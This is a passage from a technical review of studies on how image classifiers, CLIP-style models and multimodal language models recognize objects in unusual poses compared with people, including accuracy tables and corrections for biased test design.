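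### Tests that vary only the pose

With computer-rendered objects, researchers can change the pose and keep everything else the same. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) used detailed 3D models of 17 objects, including a folding chair, a table lamp and a fire engine, that a ResNet-50 recognized more than 90% of the time when upright. They rotated each object in 2-degree steps around three axes, in front of three backgrounds.

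All 38 networks did worse on the unusual poses. Accuracy fell by 29.5 points on average, and by 14.5 points for the most robust network, the largest Noisy Student model. The networks did worst when the object was rotated by 90 degrees. Those trained on very large collections generally did best, but CLIP was an exception, perhaps because it had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes. Adding the pose to CLIP's text prompt, as in "an upside-down forklift", helped only slightly.

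Abbas and Deny also tested networks on real objects, using frames from videos that online workers filmed while walking around objects in their surroundings. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary pictures of the same ten classes, and four networks, two of them CLIP models, lost almost no accuracy. Someone who walks around a chair films it from all sides but rarely from below. ObjectNet's workers turned objects over, so its poses are probably harder than those in the videos. ObjectNet's poses are also limited to those in which a person can hold or prop up an object.

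Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and newer models in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects without a background, each upright and in one or two unusual poses, and asked which of two names was correct. The wrong name was usually one that Noisy Student had ranked highly for that picture. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. All 24 later saw their pictures again without a time limit.

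| Participants or models | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five ImageNet-tuned networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With enough time, people recognized the rotated objects as well as the upright ones. SigLIP, which is trained in much the same way as CLIP, lost 14 points on the rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal language model from Google, came within about one point of people, a difference that could easily be chance with 96 rotated pictures.

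The scores for most models would probably be higher with randomly chosen poses. Ollikka and colleagues picked 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because Noisy Student got them wrong, although it fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. The five ImageNet-tuned networks scored 80.0% on the poses that Noisy Student recognized and 54.2% on the others. In the natural proportion they would score

0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2 = 76.3%

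instead of 67.1%. The same adjustment raises GPT-4o from 85% to about 91%.

The choice between two names has the opposite effect, because a model that recognizes nothing would still be right half the time by guessing. If SigLIP guessed whenever it failed to recognize an object, its 84% accuracy would mean it recognized only 68% of the objects.

People and networks also made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues measured how often two observers are right or wrong on the same pictures, and corrected this for chance:

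κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the pictures. If they agree in this way on 79%, then κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.5. The five networks agreed with each other much more than with people who had seen the pictures for 40 milliseconds. For example, all of the networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognized its overall structure.

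This seems to conflict with Borji's impression that the same ObjectNet photographs are hard for both people and models, and with models' lower accuracy on pictures that people need longer to recognize. But dim light, blur and hands in front of the object remove information that any observer needs, while a clear picture of a rotated object keeps most of that information, which people can use if they have time.

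### Views that hide the object

Some poses remove information. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) separated such views from views that are merely rare. They measured how much nine models' features changed when the camera moved slightly, and labelled the 3% of views with the largest changes as unstable. They divided the unstable views into two clusters. One contained mostly accidental views, which hide the object's structure, such as a painting seen from the edge. The other contained mostly unusual views, including upside-down objects.

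On frames from the same video collection that Abbas and Deny used, a small CLIP model recognized 78.6% of the objects in stable views, 68.5% in unusual views and 48.4% in accidental ones. These clusters of views are imperfect and also include blurred frames and partly hidden objects. The nine models agreed moderately about which views were accidental but hardly at all about which were unusual. This suggests that errors on unusual views depend on what a model has learned, so better training could remove them. Accidental views resemble the degenerate viewpoints that misled ObjectNet's annotators, and no model can reliably name an object whose shape isn't visible.

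Older tests of CLIP on rendered objects give less consistent results. In *SI-Score* (2021), CLIP models were more robust to rotation than a ResNet-50. *Objaverse* (2022) describes zero-shot CLIP models as strongly overfit to standard views, because they recognized far more objects from at least one of 12 random orientations than from a single one. That comparison exaggerates the effect of pose, because a model with an independent 30% chance of success on each picture would recognize 98.6% of objects at least once in 12 attempts. *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) avoids much of this problem by averaging over all objects of a class at each viewpoint. CLIP's accuracy from the best viewpoint was still 40.1 points above its average, but that average was only 23.8%, which suggests that the renderings were hard to recognize.

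### Newer models and ObjectNet's remaining errors

None of these tests measures how well the models of 2025 and 2026 name objects in unusual poses. Two recent studies measure related abilities. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), models had to mark the parts of a picture that belong to an object after seeing the object from other angles. DINOv3, which learned from pictures without captions, did best, and CLIP generally ranked behind the DINO models. This ranking may not hold for ObjectNet, because a model that outlines objects well may not name them well.

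*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests whether models that take both pictures and text can judge rotation. Nine open models detected rotation in 84.2% of cases, but they scored only 39.2% when estimating roughly how far an object had turned, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. Proprietary models scored higher but showed the same pattern. Naming a chair does not require knowing its angle, so a model could fail this test and still do well on ObjectNet. However, the result makes it less likely that such models recognize a tipped-over chair by working out how it has turned.

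The pose tests show that rotation alone can cause errors in models that are almost perfect on upright objects. However, they can't be used to estimate how many ObjectNet errors are due to rotation, because the rendered objects have no hands or clutter around them, and many of them are vehicles or large equipment that ObjectNet leaves out. It is also unknown whether Perception Encoder behaves more like SigLIP or more like Gemini 1.5 Flash.

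The remaining errors may not have one main cause. When Abbas and Deny rotated and shrank objects together, most networks' accuracy was close to the product of their accuracies under each change alone. If the same rule held for ObjectNet, and rotation, viewpoint and background each made a model lose only 4% of its correct answers, its accuracy would be 0.96³, or 88%. A model could then match Perception Encoder's score without being particularly weak in any one condition.

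Testing people on the photographs that Perception Encoder gets wrong could help to separate these possibilities. The model makes about 2,200 errors on the overlap classes, few enough for several people to label each photograph, choosing from the same 113 names. Errors that people also make would suggest a problem with the photograph or its label. For the other errors, the recorded rotation, viewpoint and room could show whether the model fails more often under particular conditions.
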